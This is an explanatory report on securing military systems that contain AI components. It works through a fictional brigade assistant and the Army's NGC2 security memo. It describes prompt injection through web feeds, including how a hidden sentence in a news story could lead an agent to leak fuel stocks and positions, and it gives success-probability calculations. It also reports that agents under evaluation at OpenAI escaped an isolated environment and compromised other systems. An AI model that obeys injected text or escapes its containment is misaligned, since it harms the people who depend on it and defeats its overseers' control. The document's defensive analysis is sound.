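# Securing military systems that use AI: assessing and protecting the whole system

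## AI components, military networks and how their security is judged

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, summarise reports, plan the movement of supplies and find targets. This software depends on other equipment and on people. A program that recognises vehicles, for example, needs a camera, a radio link, a computer to run on and a person who reads the result, and the force usually owned and defended most of those things before it adopted the AI. An attacker who cannot break the AI may still reach it through a sensor, a supplier, a database or a tired member of staff. Securing a military system that uses AI therefore means examining the whole system, including the parts that contain no AI.

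An *AI component* is a trained model together with the software that feeds it inputs and passes on its outputs. An *operational system* is the AI components, other software, networks, sensors, people and procedures that work together to do a military task. *Integration* means connecting an AI component to the operational system's data, networks, tools and people. The *attack surface* is all the places where an attacker could put something in, take something out or disrupt the work, and every connection adds to it.

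### What a model is, and how it differs from other software

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. A training program sets the weights by running the model on examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference, many millions of times. A model that recognises vehicles is trained on images that people have labelled. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, is trained on enormous quantities of text. It first learns to predict the next fragment of text and then, in further training, to answer requests. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy, study or alter the model.

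A model's weights normally stay fixed in use, so a model trained in spring has no information about this morning's fuel stocks. In *retrieval*, software supplies such information by fetching documents or records at the moment of use and giving them to the model as context, along with the user's question. The US Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, works roughly this way, drawing on a curated collection of approved Army guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An *agent* is an AI component that takes actions itself, such as running code, querying databases or sending messages. It usually works in a loop, using the result of one action as input for the next.

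If an ordinary fuel-planning program adds up the wrong column, an engineer can find the faulty line of code, correct it and test the correction. An AI model has no such line. It consists of billions of numbers, none of which by itself stands for "tank" or "keep this secret". Testers can measure how often the model errs on the cases they try, and from that estimate how it will do on others. Attackers can exploit this in two ways that have no close equivalent in older software. In *data poisoning*, they corrupt the data a model learns from or consults so that it behaves as they wish. In *evasion*, they alter the model's input during use, for instance by changing a vehicle's appearance, so that its output is wrong.

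A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as a single stream of text. A well-built database program, by contrast, keeps commands separate from data, so a name typed into a form is never treated as a command. Suppliers train their models to give the operator's text priority, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. A sentence hidden in a retrieved report can still change the output as though the operator had written it, which is called *prompt injection*.

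### What security means here

Security engineers classify harm to a system as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Confidentiality* means that only people with permission can read the information. Garrett Lee, a sales executive in the Enterprise Security Group of the chip and software company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical military example in November 2026, which MeriTalk reported. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply-chain information, equipment readiness data and deployment plans, each properly protected, and somebody asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems over the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of the force's weak points that no single document contained. Lee's company sells security products, but the concern is not new. The US Department of Defense (DoD) already tells its data teams to plan for the risk of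 aggregating information (DoD, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*).

*Integrity* means that information and software stay accurate and that nobody changes them without permission. During the 2026 war with Iran, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, built a tool that collected State Department cables and summarised those affecting access, basing and overflight, according to an interview with a command official relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). If an intruder altered a cable, or the model garbled it, the summary could show a closed airspace as open. Planners would then route aircraft into it, with no visible sign of an error.

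*Availability* means that the system works when people need it. Another of the command's tools summarized the last 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that had previously taken staff four to five person-hours, by the official's own figures. If that tool fails during an operation, the command needs staff who have the time to do the job and still know how. According to DoD's guide, confidentiality and integrity are often the primary concerns for AI systems, but availability also matters because troops rely on timely information.

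How far to go in protecting each of the three depends on what the system is for, and *systems security engineering* starts from that purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards federal agencies follow, describes this discipline in its Special Publication 800-160 as building security into a whole system throughout its life, from the first statement of what it must do, through design, purchase and use, to retirement. The engineer begins with the losses that the people who depend on the system could not accept, such as an army's fuel convoy being sent to the wrong valley. The design then has to make such losses unlikely, or limit them, whether the cause is an enemy, a careless operator or a failed part. An inspector who checks a finished product against a list of controls may find the same flaws, but later, when they cost more to fix.

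In the US military, one named person, the *authorising official*, formally accepts the security risk of running a system and grants its *authorisation to operate* (ATO). The official approves the system that hosts the model, with the evidence about the model attached.

### The networks

The US military keeps its information on separate networks according to how much damage its disclosure would do. NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, carries unclassified work and connects to the public internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information classified up to secret. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top secret intelligence. A user with accounts on all three may still be unable to copy a file from one to another, because information may cross only through approved procedures and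 equipment that inspects it.

*Controlled unclassified information* is material that the government has not classified but that laws or rules still require it to protect, such as personnel records and many technical drawings. The department sorts the cloud services it rents by *Impact Level*: level 2 for public information, level 4 for controlled unclassified information, level 5 for more sensitive controlled unclassified information, and level 6 for information classified as secret.

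These divisions affect what an AI component can do. A model running on SIPRNet needs a copy of its weights on that network, and news from the open internet has to cross a boundary to reach it. The divisions also complicate training. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) reports that James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and that he also asked how to provide computing "containerized at the edge".

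The *tactical edge* is the forward end of a military network: command posts in tents, vehicles, aircraft and the devices that troops carry. Links there are slow, and an enemy may jam them. A headquarters at the edge cannot count on reaching a model in a distant data centre, so it may have to run one locally. A local model tends to be smaller and to get updates late, and an enemy could capture the hardware with the weights on it.

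### Where AI sits in US forces in late 2026

The most widely used service is GenAI.mil, a website that opened in December 2025 and gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) announced on 23 June that over 1.6 million personnel had used the site in its first six months. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that by late September Mazol put the figure at 1.7 million out of 3 million, with about half a million using the site nearly every day. He compared this with roughly 80,000 users of generative AI in the whole department before the present administration. A day later Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, said up to 2 million people used it each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Weekly users cannot outnumber total users,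 so either one of the figures is wrong or the two men were counting different things. The half a million figure is the most useful for security because it is the closest to a count of people whose daily work now depends on the service.

The site's first model was a version of Google's Gemini, which the department cleared for Impact Level 5. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed at the end of August 2026 (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Mazol said that the department would also put leading commercial models on SIPRNet and JWICS. In June, the AI office counted "hundreds of thousands" of agents that users had built on GenAI.mil. That total does not distinguish agents that answer questions using saved instructions from agents that can act on other systems, which carry far more risk.

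The Maven Smart System, developed by the US software company Palantir, is closer to combat. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI effort that began about a decade ago. The system combines object detections from drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and logistics data, and commanders use it to see the battlefield and pick targets. According to Mazol, it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Stanley, an official promoting the programme, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, but that claim does not establish how much the AI contributed.

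Marine Corps access to Maven has also expanded to more networks. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Corps' earlier licence covered only selected units, and only on SIPRNet. Since 1 October 2026, Marines in covered units, which now include the reserves, can have accounts on any network they are cleared for. This includes the unclassified, secret and top secret versions of Maven, according to an unnamed source quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. By then the Marines had replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application.

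Work on the top secret networks is at an earlier stage. In 2026, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, set up a joint task force to assess how commercial models can run safely on their most sensitive systems. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarizes reporting by Politico, which relied on three unnamed people. By that account, a Cyber Command officer leads the group and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the expertise. The agencies acted because new models, starting with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April, find software vulnerabilities faster than the best human hackers. They are therefore also preparing to defend their networks against these models.

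Two names have changed in current US documents. The Trump administration has rebranded the Department of Defense as the Department of War and told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The department's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) notes, citing Military.com's account of Marine Corps guidance, that the new term covers the same technologies and does not change the security rules.

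### A worked example: the brigade headquarters assistant

Much of the work that reporters describe these systems doing is staff work, such as reading, summarising and filling in forms. The Marines' situation reports are one example. Another is an agent that a Pentagon team built for the White House's World Cup task force. According to the team leader, it cut the time to produce a spot report (a short message about something just observed) from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A fictional assistant that does several of these jobs is a convenient example because it raises most of the security problems that a real one would.

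Picture a US Army brigade of a few thousand soldiers. Its headquarters has a commercial language model running on two servers in the command post, on the secret network. Three streams of material reach the model:

- Unit reports. The battalions send typed messages about their position, casualties, fuel and ammunition.
- Drone detections. A separate image-recognition model examines the drone video and marks possible vehicles. The assistant never receives the video, only a line of text with the type of vehicle, the place, the time and a confidence score.
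- Web feeds. Local news, weather and social media posts come from the open internet and pass through an inspection device into the secret network.

The assistant also consults a logistics database of the brigade's stocks, vehicles and spare parts. It writes a summary for the commander every six hours and drafts requests for supplies and reconnaissance flights. It cannot send the requests itself, so an officer reads each draft and approves, changes or rejects it. Because the assistant queries the database itself, it counts as an agent, though a limited one.

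On an ordinary night, a battalion might report that it has fuel for another 20 hours. The drone model marks three trucks beside a bridge on the usual supply road, with a confidence of 0.71, and a local news site reports that flooding has closed the bridge. The assistant looks up the nearest fuel tankers in the database, then drafts a resupply request that uses a longer road and a request for a drone to look at the bridge at first light. The officer on shift has a half-page summary and the two drafts to read. She approves the drone flight, then calls the battalion to check its fuel figure before approving the resupply.

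She can't check the bridge as easily. Soldiers with accounts on the secret network wrote the fuel report, and a contractor's model produced the truck detection, but anyone with an internet connection could have written the news story. The summary shows all three in the same typeface.

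## Why a secure model does not make a secure system

Even if the brigade's language model and the contractor's drone model had each passed every security test their makers could devise, the officer on shift would still have a news story of unknown origin in her summary, and the assistant that read the story could still query a secret logistics database. Separate tests of the two models cannot show whether that arrangement is safe. The argument for assessing the whole system starts from this limitation. It has three premises, and anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one of them.

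### The argument

Security concerns what an attacker can cause in a particular setting. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) describes a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviour that let someone break a security policy, written or unwritten. Software defects can cause one, and so can configuration choices or unexpected interactions between systems. One example is a Linux computer on which a careless administrator has let every user alter a folder of core programs. The software is sound, but the administrator has deployed it insecurely.

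The same holds for a language model. One that lists the brigade's fuel stocks for a logistics officer is doing its job, but if the same model lists them for a visiting contractor, the brigade has a breach. So nobody can say whether a model is secure without knowing where it will run, who will use it and what must not happen. Traditional safety engineering takes this approach, according to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025). It judges a self-driving car, for example, against the roads, speed limits and weather the car will meet. Work on the most advanced AI models, by contrast, typically looks at properties that apply in any setting, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. A force that buys a model based on such results still knows very little about whether the model will be secure in that force's headquarters.

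The second premise is that integrating a model changes the system around it. Before the brigade installed its assistant, a few clerks could query the logistics database. Now a program that reads internet news can query it too, with permission to see every stock record, and the figures go into a summary that more people read. The brigade has added a connection, a privilege and a data flow without changing the database's code. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, warns that AI gives hackers new entry points to military systems. She wants states to measure how a vulnerability would affect the specific area where they integrate AI. Her piece is a policy commentary and contains no measurements.

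The third premise, that parts which pass their own tests can combine into an unsafe whole, needs more evidence. Some comes from *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which describes how researchers attacked their own organisation's systems with full access to them. The weaknesses they found often lay in ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not fix them. Models often acted on other models' outputs, so one model's mistake became the next one's input. These findings come from a single organisation. In *Learned-Database Systems Security* (2022), another team studied databases that use machine-learning models internally to improve performance, and tested attacks on three prominent ones. They concluded that such models are especially dangerous when they serve several users who do not trust one another.

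The brigade has a similar problem. Its inspection device screens incoming files for malicious code and lets the bridge story through because plain text contains none. The language model answers staff questions accurately. The database checks that each query comes from an account with permission, and the assistant's account has it. All three work as specified, but together they let anyone who can publish a web page get text to a program that can read the brigade's fuel stock data. None of the three specifications covers this.

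This conclusion holds for any loss that depends on a route through several parts. "No outsider's text may cause the release of stock figures" is a requirement on everything between the web page and the person who reads the figures, so testers can check it only on the assembled system. Some faults do lie within one part. For example, if a thief can copy the model's weights from a badly configured server, an engineer can find and fix the fault on that server.

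People have made this argument for machine learning in general and for defence. The survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) concludes that effort should shift from particular models and algorithms towards security as a whole. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related case about misuse, comparing a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. For defence, *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* distinguishes securing a model from securing the overall system. It treats the first as important but not sufficient, and adds that research had until recently concentrated on models.

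*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model inside an agent as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules in the system around it, much as an operating system does with the programs it runs. Engineers have long built secure systems out of unreliable parts. A secure model is not enough to make a system secure, and if engineers can do the same with agents, it is not necessary for preventing some kinds of loss.

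### What a 1% failure rate means

Suppose tests show that the model follows a hostile instruction hidden in a document (prompt injection) only 1% of the time. An attacker who controls a local news site places 50 such documents a day in the brigade's feed. The model resists each one with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, it resists all 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The chance of at least one success in a day is therefore

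1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. A better model helps less than one might hope, because the attacker can come back tomorrow:

| Hostile documents the model follows | One day (50 documents) | One week (350) | 30 days (1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 30% | 78% |

To keep the monthly chance below 1%, the model could obey the instructions in no more than about one hostile document in 150,000. Testers would need roughly 450,000 attempts with no successes to be 95% confident that it met this limit.

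Real attempts are not independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate the risk. If the model always follows certain wordings and never follows others, sending 50 copies of one randomly chosen text has only a 1% chance of working. But an attacker who has a copy of the same model can try thousands of wordings in private and send the one that works. The 1% figure means little against that attacker, because it is an average over the wordings the testers chose.

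The harm a successful attack can do depends on the rest of the system, even when the model, its test score and the 39% stay the same. If the assistant can only display text, the harm is a bad summary. It might describe a flooded bridge as open, and if the officer believes it, a convoy could take the wrong road. That is serious, but she can still telephone the battalion to check, and the stock figures have not left the headquarters. If the brigade also lets the assistant send messages through an approved gateway, so that it can book lorries from a civilian haulage firm, the same hidden sentence could lead it to put the brigade's fuel stocks and positions into a message that the attacker will read. The brigade could not undo that leak.

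The brigade can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* recommends working out how much effort an attack takes, and suggests that a system stop feeding inputs to a model after several wrong ones. If the brigade's feed accepted only five items a day from each unvetted source, the news-site attacker's daily chance would fall from 39% to about 5%, the same reduction as making the model ten times as resistant. An attacker with ten websites would be back at 39%, so the limit's value depends on how well the brigade can tell whether different websites belong to the same attacker.

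### The Army's command-and-control memo

The US Army ran into this problem in 2025. It is developing Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to replace the separate systems it uses to manage fire, logistics and airspace. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes four layers in *Army Modernization* (2026). Radios and satellite links move the data, and an infrastructure layer stores and processes it. Above these are a common data layer, where the Army expects to run the AI services, and the applications that soldiers use. On 18 July 2025 the Army announced a prototype agreement with a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software (U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025)). The deal was worth about $100 million, and Anduril's partners included Palantir and Microsoft.

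Seven weeks later, on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal memo about the prototype. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the Army's chief information office and the authorising official for NGC2. The trade publication Breaking Defense obtained the memo and reported it first. Reuters also saw the memo and gave the most detailed account, which BNN Bloomberg published as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

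Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetected access. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One of these had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three more, still under review, each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. The two counts are not comparable, because unassessed findings may turn out to be harmless. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also blamed a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

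The memo became public at the start of October, and the Army and the companies replied within days. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that the process had helped the programme office and the vendor to sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and put mitigations in place (Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). Anduril called the report "an outdated snapshot" and said that it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Later that month Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the form of the complaint, saying that a conversation would have brought the right people together (Washington Technology, *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025). However, a conversation leaves no record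 for the next authorising official.

Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, accused the leakers of bad faith. He said the company had since "turned on all of the features that Lattice, its networking software, already had", and that the initial prototype had not included them. If that is right, the controls existed but the deployed system ran without them, which Spring and colleagues call a configuration vulnerability. Palantir's reply also does not show that the whole system was secure, because its platform could be free of flaws while every user of the combined system could still read everything.

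In the press accounts, all of the faults lay outside any model. A system with no AI can also have unrestricted access, missing logs and unassessed code. But reporters quoted only parts of the memo and do not say whether Chiulli's office tested any models, so their accounts do not show that the models were secure. The case is also weak evidence that AI in particular creates new weaknesses, because the Army had trouble with connected battlefield systems well before language models. In 2015 the Pentagon's testing office warned that vulnerabilities in an earlier Army network, WIN-T Increment 2, put the whole defence network at risk because so many systems were interconnected (Fortune, 2016).

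The memo does support the claim that a good model would not have made the system secure. These faults would have affected a model once someone connected it. A retrieval tool running with an ordinary user's access could have drawn on every record in the system, including ones the person asking had no clearance to see. If a hostile document had then steered the model, investigators would have had no log to trace it with.

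The Army has since changed how it works. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and that each application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment. Army leaders told reporters that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with the memo. Better evidence of the change is that Army Cyber Command has run cyber defence assessments alongside the tests over the past year. According to GAO, an evaluation of a test held in January and February 2026 listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future events, so some of the whole-system work remained to be done five months after the memo. GAO's own audit covered cost and schedule and did not test security.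 Meanwhile, the Army has begun to issue the system more widely. Lawrence's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026) reports that III Armored Corps is the first unit to give up an older network for the prototype under a new fielding process.

### Whether whole-system assessment is too slow or has no end

Officials who run these programmes often answer security concerns by pointing to the risks of delay. Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, said that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough" (Terrill, 2026, *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*). The argument has some force, because a unit that waits for a new system keeps using the old one, which may be no safer, as the WIN-T findings suggest. A fair assessment compares the new system's risks with those of the equipment it replaces.

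The objection assumes that assessment happens once, at the end. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested NGC2, told reporters that taking a finished platform apart for its security scans "would take forever". The Army instead scans each piece of software as it integrates it and continues scanning it in use. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically while investigators worked out whether someone had compromised it. This answers the complaint about speed fairly well. It does less to answer the third premise, because scanning 40 applications one at a time doesn't test how they work together. Assessments of the running platform, like Army Cyber Command's, could catch a bad combination. Quarantine also reduces availability if the division needs the suspect application at the time.

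Assessors cannot realistically test every combination of applications in a large system. Forty applications form 780 pairs, and faults can involve three or four applications at once. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* states that completely predicting and controlling a system made of people and technology is unrealistic, and that even drawing its boundary can be difficult. Assessors can limit the work by starting, as systems security engineering does, with the losses the brigade could not accept and tracing back the routes to each. They stop when every route they have found has either a barrier or a named official who accepts the risk. They can still miss a route, so the result is a judgement as of a given date, and it no longer holds once somebody adds an application.

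### Faults that surrounding software cannot fix

One objection to advice on securing the whole system is that it takes attention away from a faulty model. If a drone's model mistakes plywood decoys for trucks, no access rule or log will correct the mistake. According to *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, the US Army Research Laboratory has shown that stickers on vehicles can stop an AI system from recognising them as military targets.

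This is partly right, and it is consistent with system-level assessment. The model is part of the system, so a whole-system assessment has to include the model's error rates. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) takes a similar position on agents, calling for a more robust model combined with limits enforced by the system and guardrails for the user.

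Surrounding measures can still reduce the harm from a flaw they don't remove. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the flaw, from a mitigation, which lowers its impact. For example, a brigade could mitigate the flaw by requiring a second kind of sensor, such as radar, to confirm any vehicle sighting before it acts. The drone model would be as easy to fool as before, but the attacker would have to fool the radar as well. Such measures can take time and reduce performance, and an army that requires two sensors will sometimes miss a real truck.

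How well the surrounding software can protect against a compromised model depends on whether the model's output is an action or a judgement. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares a language model to a computer user who may fall for a fraudulent email, and argues that an agent's security mechanisms should hold even when an attacker has compromised the model. Software can do that for actions, for example by refusing to send a message to an unknown address whatever reasons the model gives. It cannot do the same for a judgement, because a false summary and a true one are both text for the officer to read. If the brigade wants the assistant mainly for its judgement, the quality of the model matters a great deal, and the surrounding software can at best provide a second opinion.

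### Whether an isolated network is protection enough

The brigade's assistant runs on the secret network, which helps protect it because the public cannot reach that network. If the brigade also removed the web feed, it would block all 50 hostile documents that arrive that way each day. No improvement to the model could block as many.

The brigade still uses the feed because it wants to know about the bridge. Other things cross the boundary too, including model updates and contractors' software. Isolation also does nothing about the people already inside. Chiulli's memo listed insider threats and data spillage (information ending up where it should not be) alongside external attacks. On a platform where every user can open everything, one dishonest or careless user can expose any of it.

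Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally, with some of the model's safeguards reduced, got out of their isolated environment through infrastructure it shared with other systems. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the incident as an example of why protection has to sit outside the model. Classified military networks have far stricter rules about connections than a company's test environment, but the engineers believed that environment was isolated, and they were wrong because of a shared component. An assessment of the whole system therefore has to include checking whether its network is isolated.

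The usual alternative is *zero trust*, under which a user or program gets no access merely for being on the right network. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a version for AI in which agents, datasets, tools and processing pipelines each need their own verification and access controls. In the brigade, the assistant would have to prove its identity to the logistics database for each query and would get only the records that the current task required. If a hostile document got past the inspection device, the attacker could then steal much less data.

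### Whether human approval settles the matter

An officer reads every request that the brigade's assistant drafts, and nothing leaves without her approval. If she catches nine in ten of the drafts that a hostile document has corrupted, her review helps about as much as a tenfold improvement in the model. With the 1% model and 50 documents a day, the chance that at least one bad draft gets through falls from 39% to about 5% a day. Over 30 days, the chance is still 78%, the figure in the bottom row of the table.

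Nine in ten may also be too high an estimate. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* lists over-reliance among the main risks of military AI, because people who trust a system's recommendations become less inclined to question them. Recent research suggests that they also lose the skill to do the work themselves. An officer who has approved 200 good drafts in a row will read the next one quickly. Tired staff also work around controls that get in their way. An early version of the NGC2 tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves and in moving vehicles, until commanders pushed the vendors to replace the passwords with a single login and further controls in the background.

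Her approval also covers only what reaches her. She sees the finished draft, but not the database records the assistant looked up to write it or the report it left out of the summary. She can check a claim only if she has another way to verify it. On the night of the flood, she could ring the battalion about its fuel, but she had no similar way to check what the draft said about the bridge.

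## Mapping the system and tracing attack paths through it

The officer on shift sees a finished draft and has no time to ask where each line came from. Someone has to work that out in advance for every draft the assistant could write and record it where a colleague can check it. Security engineers do this with a map, which is a drawing of the system with lists attached, showing what each part receives, from whom, and what it can reach. They then look for *attack paths*, the routes an attacker could take from a point within reach to a loss the brigade could not accept.

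Much of this work used to consist of listing faults. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence command, explained in a speech on 10 September 2026 why such lists no longer suffice. He said security teams once concentrated on critical vulnerabilities, but attackers can now use AI to chain together flaws that each look insignificant (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). An engineer can see such a chain only by looking at how the parts of the system connect.

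### Name the mission and the losses

Mapping begins with the job the system does. DoD tells system owners to identify the mission and the types of information involved as early as possible. They have to learn this from the brigade's operations and logistics officers, who know the consequences of a failure, because the software supplier can't tell them.

The assistant's mission is to keep the commander informed and the battalions supplied. The officers agree on three losses:

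- The enemy learns the brigade's fuel stocks and positions.
- A battalion runs out of fuel because the headquarters sent its convoy to the wrong place, or sent none.
- The commander goes 12 hours, or two summaries, without a usable picture during an operation.

Each item on the list describes harm to the brigade. "An intruder gets into the server" is not on it because that is one of many ways a loss could happen, and the engineers will reach it later. The list has to stay short because the engineers must trace every route to every item.

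### List the functions the mission depends on

Next, the engineers list the functions the mission needs to succeed, without naming products: receive battalion reports, recognise vehicles in drone video, read local news, look up stocks, write the summary, draft requests, approve them and send them. They note beside each function the losses it could contribute to and how long the headquarters can manage without it.

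Some functions matter more than others. If the news feed fails, the brigade loses some warning about roads, whereas a database failure leaves the assistant unable to report where the fuel is. Approving requests could contribute to two of the three losses, but an inventory of computers would omit it because a person does it by reading a screen. A list of functions also remains useful when the equipment changes. If the contractor replaces the drone model, the engineers need only check how vehicle recognition has changed.

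### Draw the parts, data flows, accounts and outside connections

The engineers then draw everything that carries out the functions. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, provides a usable checklist: sensors, data conditioning, algorithms, computing, the ways people work with the output, and the users. *Data conditioning* means turning raw input into a consistent form. By some accounts it takes nearly 80% of the time spent building an AI application, but users rarely see it. In the brigade, one small program turns each drone detection into a line of text and another strips the formatting from news pages. The engineers put both on the map because either could change what the model reads.

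An arrow on the map is a *data flow*, and the engineers record who can change its content.

| Data flow | Who can change its content | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion reports | Soldiers with accounts on the secret network | The model |
| Drone detections | The contractor, and anyone who can alter what the camera sees | The model |
| News and social media | Anyone with an internet connection | The inspection device, then the model |
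| Stock records | Logistics clerks, and any program with permission to write | The model |
| Model updates | The supplier | The assistant's servers |
| Drafted requests | Everyone in the rows above | The officer |

The last row follows from the others because anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the drafts it writes.

The engineers next add accounts to the map, including *service accounts*, which belong to programs and are easy to overlook. The assistant uses one to query the logistics database at any hour without anyone typing a password. DoD says that organisations should limit access to authorised users, service accounts and devices, and limit the kinds of transaction each may carry out. The engineers record what the assistant's account can actually do. It can read every stock record in the brigade, because the installer found it easier to grant access to all of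 them than to list the ones the assistant needed.

The last items are the outside connections: the web feed, the link to the drone's ground station, the supplier's updates and the laptop that the contractor's technician plugs in for maintenance. The engineers find one more by asking the supply clerk what happens to an approved request. She says that when the army is short of tankers, she sends a copy through an approved gateway to a civilian haulage firm, which reads it in an ordinary email account. No diagram shows this link, and text written by the assistant can leave the secret network through it.

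### Mark the trust boundaries

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Network engineers tend to draw it at a piece of equipment, such as the brigade's inspection device. The bridge story then counts as trusted once it has passed through the device, even though the device does not check who wrote it or whether it is true.

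A safer rule is to trust anything a model writes no more than the least trusted thing it has read. Under this rule, the assistant's database queries cross a trust boundary, as do its drafts when they reach the officer, because a stranger's news story may have shaped both. The rule is strict, since one news item would make an entire summary untrusted. The brigade can limit this effect by having the model summarise news separately, so that nothing from the internet reaches the rest of the summary.

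The engineers also mark information that leaves the system. The clerk's message to the haulage firm goes from a secret network to a mailbox that the brigade doesn't control, so they note which details the firm needs and which it must never receive.

### Where the official's responsibility ends

An *authorisation boundary* surrounds the parts of a system that one official's security approval covers. It doesn't have to match the trust boundaries, and attackers may cross it. DoD draws it around the *infrastructure layer*, the servers and software that host the model. The model doesn't need its own authorisation, but assessors examine it under a separate procedure called Assess Only.

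An organisation can usually add a model to an approved system without a new authorisation, but a change in the system's risk should trigger one. The authorising official needs to know what the model will connect to before deciding whether a new authorisation is required.

DoD tells organisations to assess the interconnections and data streams that the AI depends on, under security control CA-3. When an AI system interacts with a system outside its boundary, an *interconnection security agreement* must set out the interaction and who has authority over it. This is partly to stop defenders from mistaking the AI's activity for an attack, since an assistant that sends hundreds of queries at three in the morning looks much like an intruder copying the database. The agreement also keeps the AI's activity within an agreed scope.

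The brigade's system boundary includes its two servers, the model and the assistant's software. Another organisation owns the logistics database and holds a separate approval for it, so the link to it needs an agreement. A useful agreement would list the service account, the records it may read, its normal number of queries an hour and the person to call if that number jumps. The drone contractor's feed also needs an agreement.

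The brigade can't sign an agreement with the unknown author of a news story. It can sign one with the unit that runs the inspection device, but that would cover only the device's checks, and the reader would still have to judge whether the news is true. The clerk's gateway has its own rules, which date from when people typed every request themselves.

### Working back from the losses: STPA-Sec

Once the engineers have mapped the system, they trace routes between entry points and losses. They can start at either end, and there is a method for each direction.

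System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses analysts want to prevent. It comes from safety engineering and rests on Nancy Leveson's argument that accidents are failures of control, which can happen even when no part breaks (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026)). STPA-Sec, the security version, follows the same steps, but when analysts work out how each loss could arise in the last step, they also consider people who would cause it on purpose.

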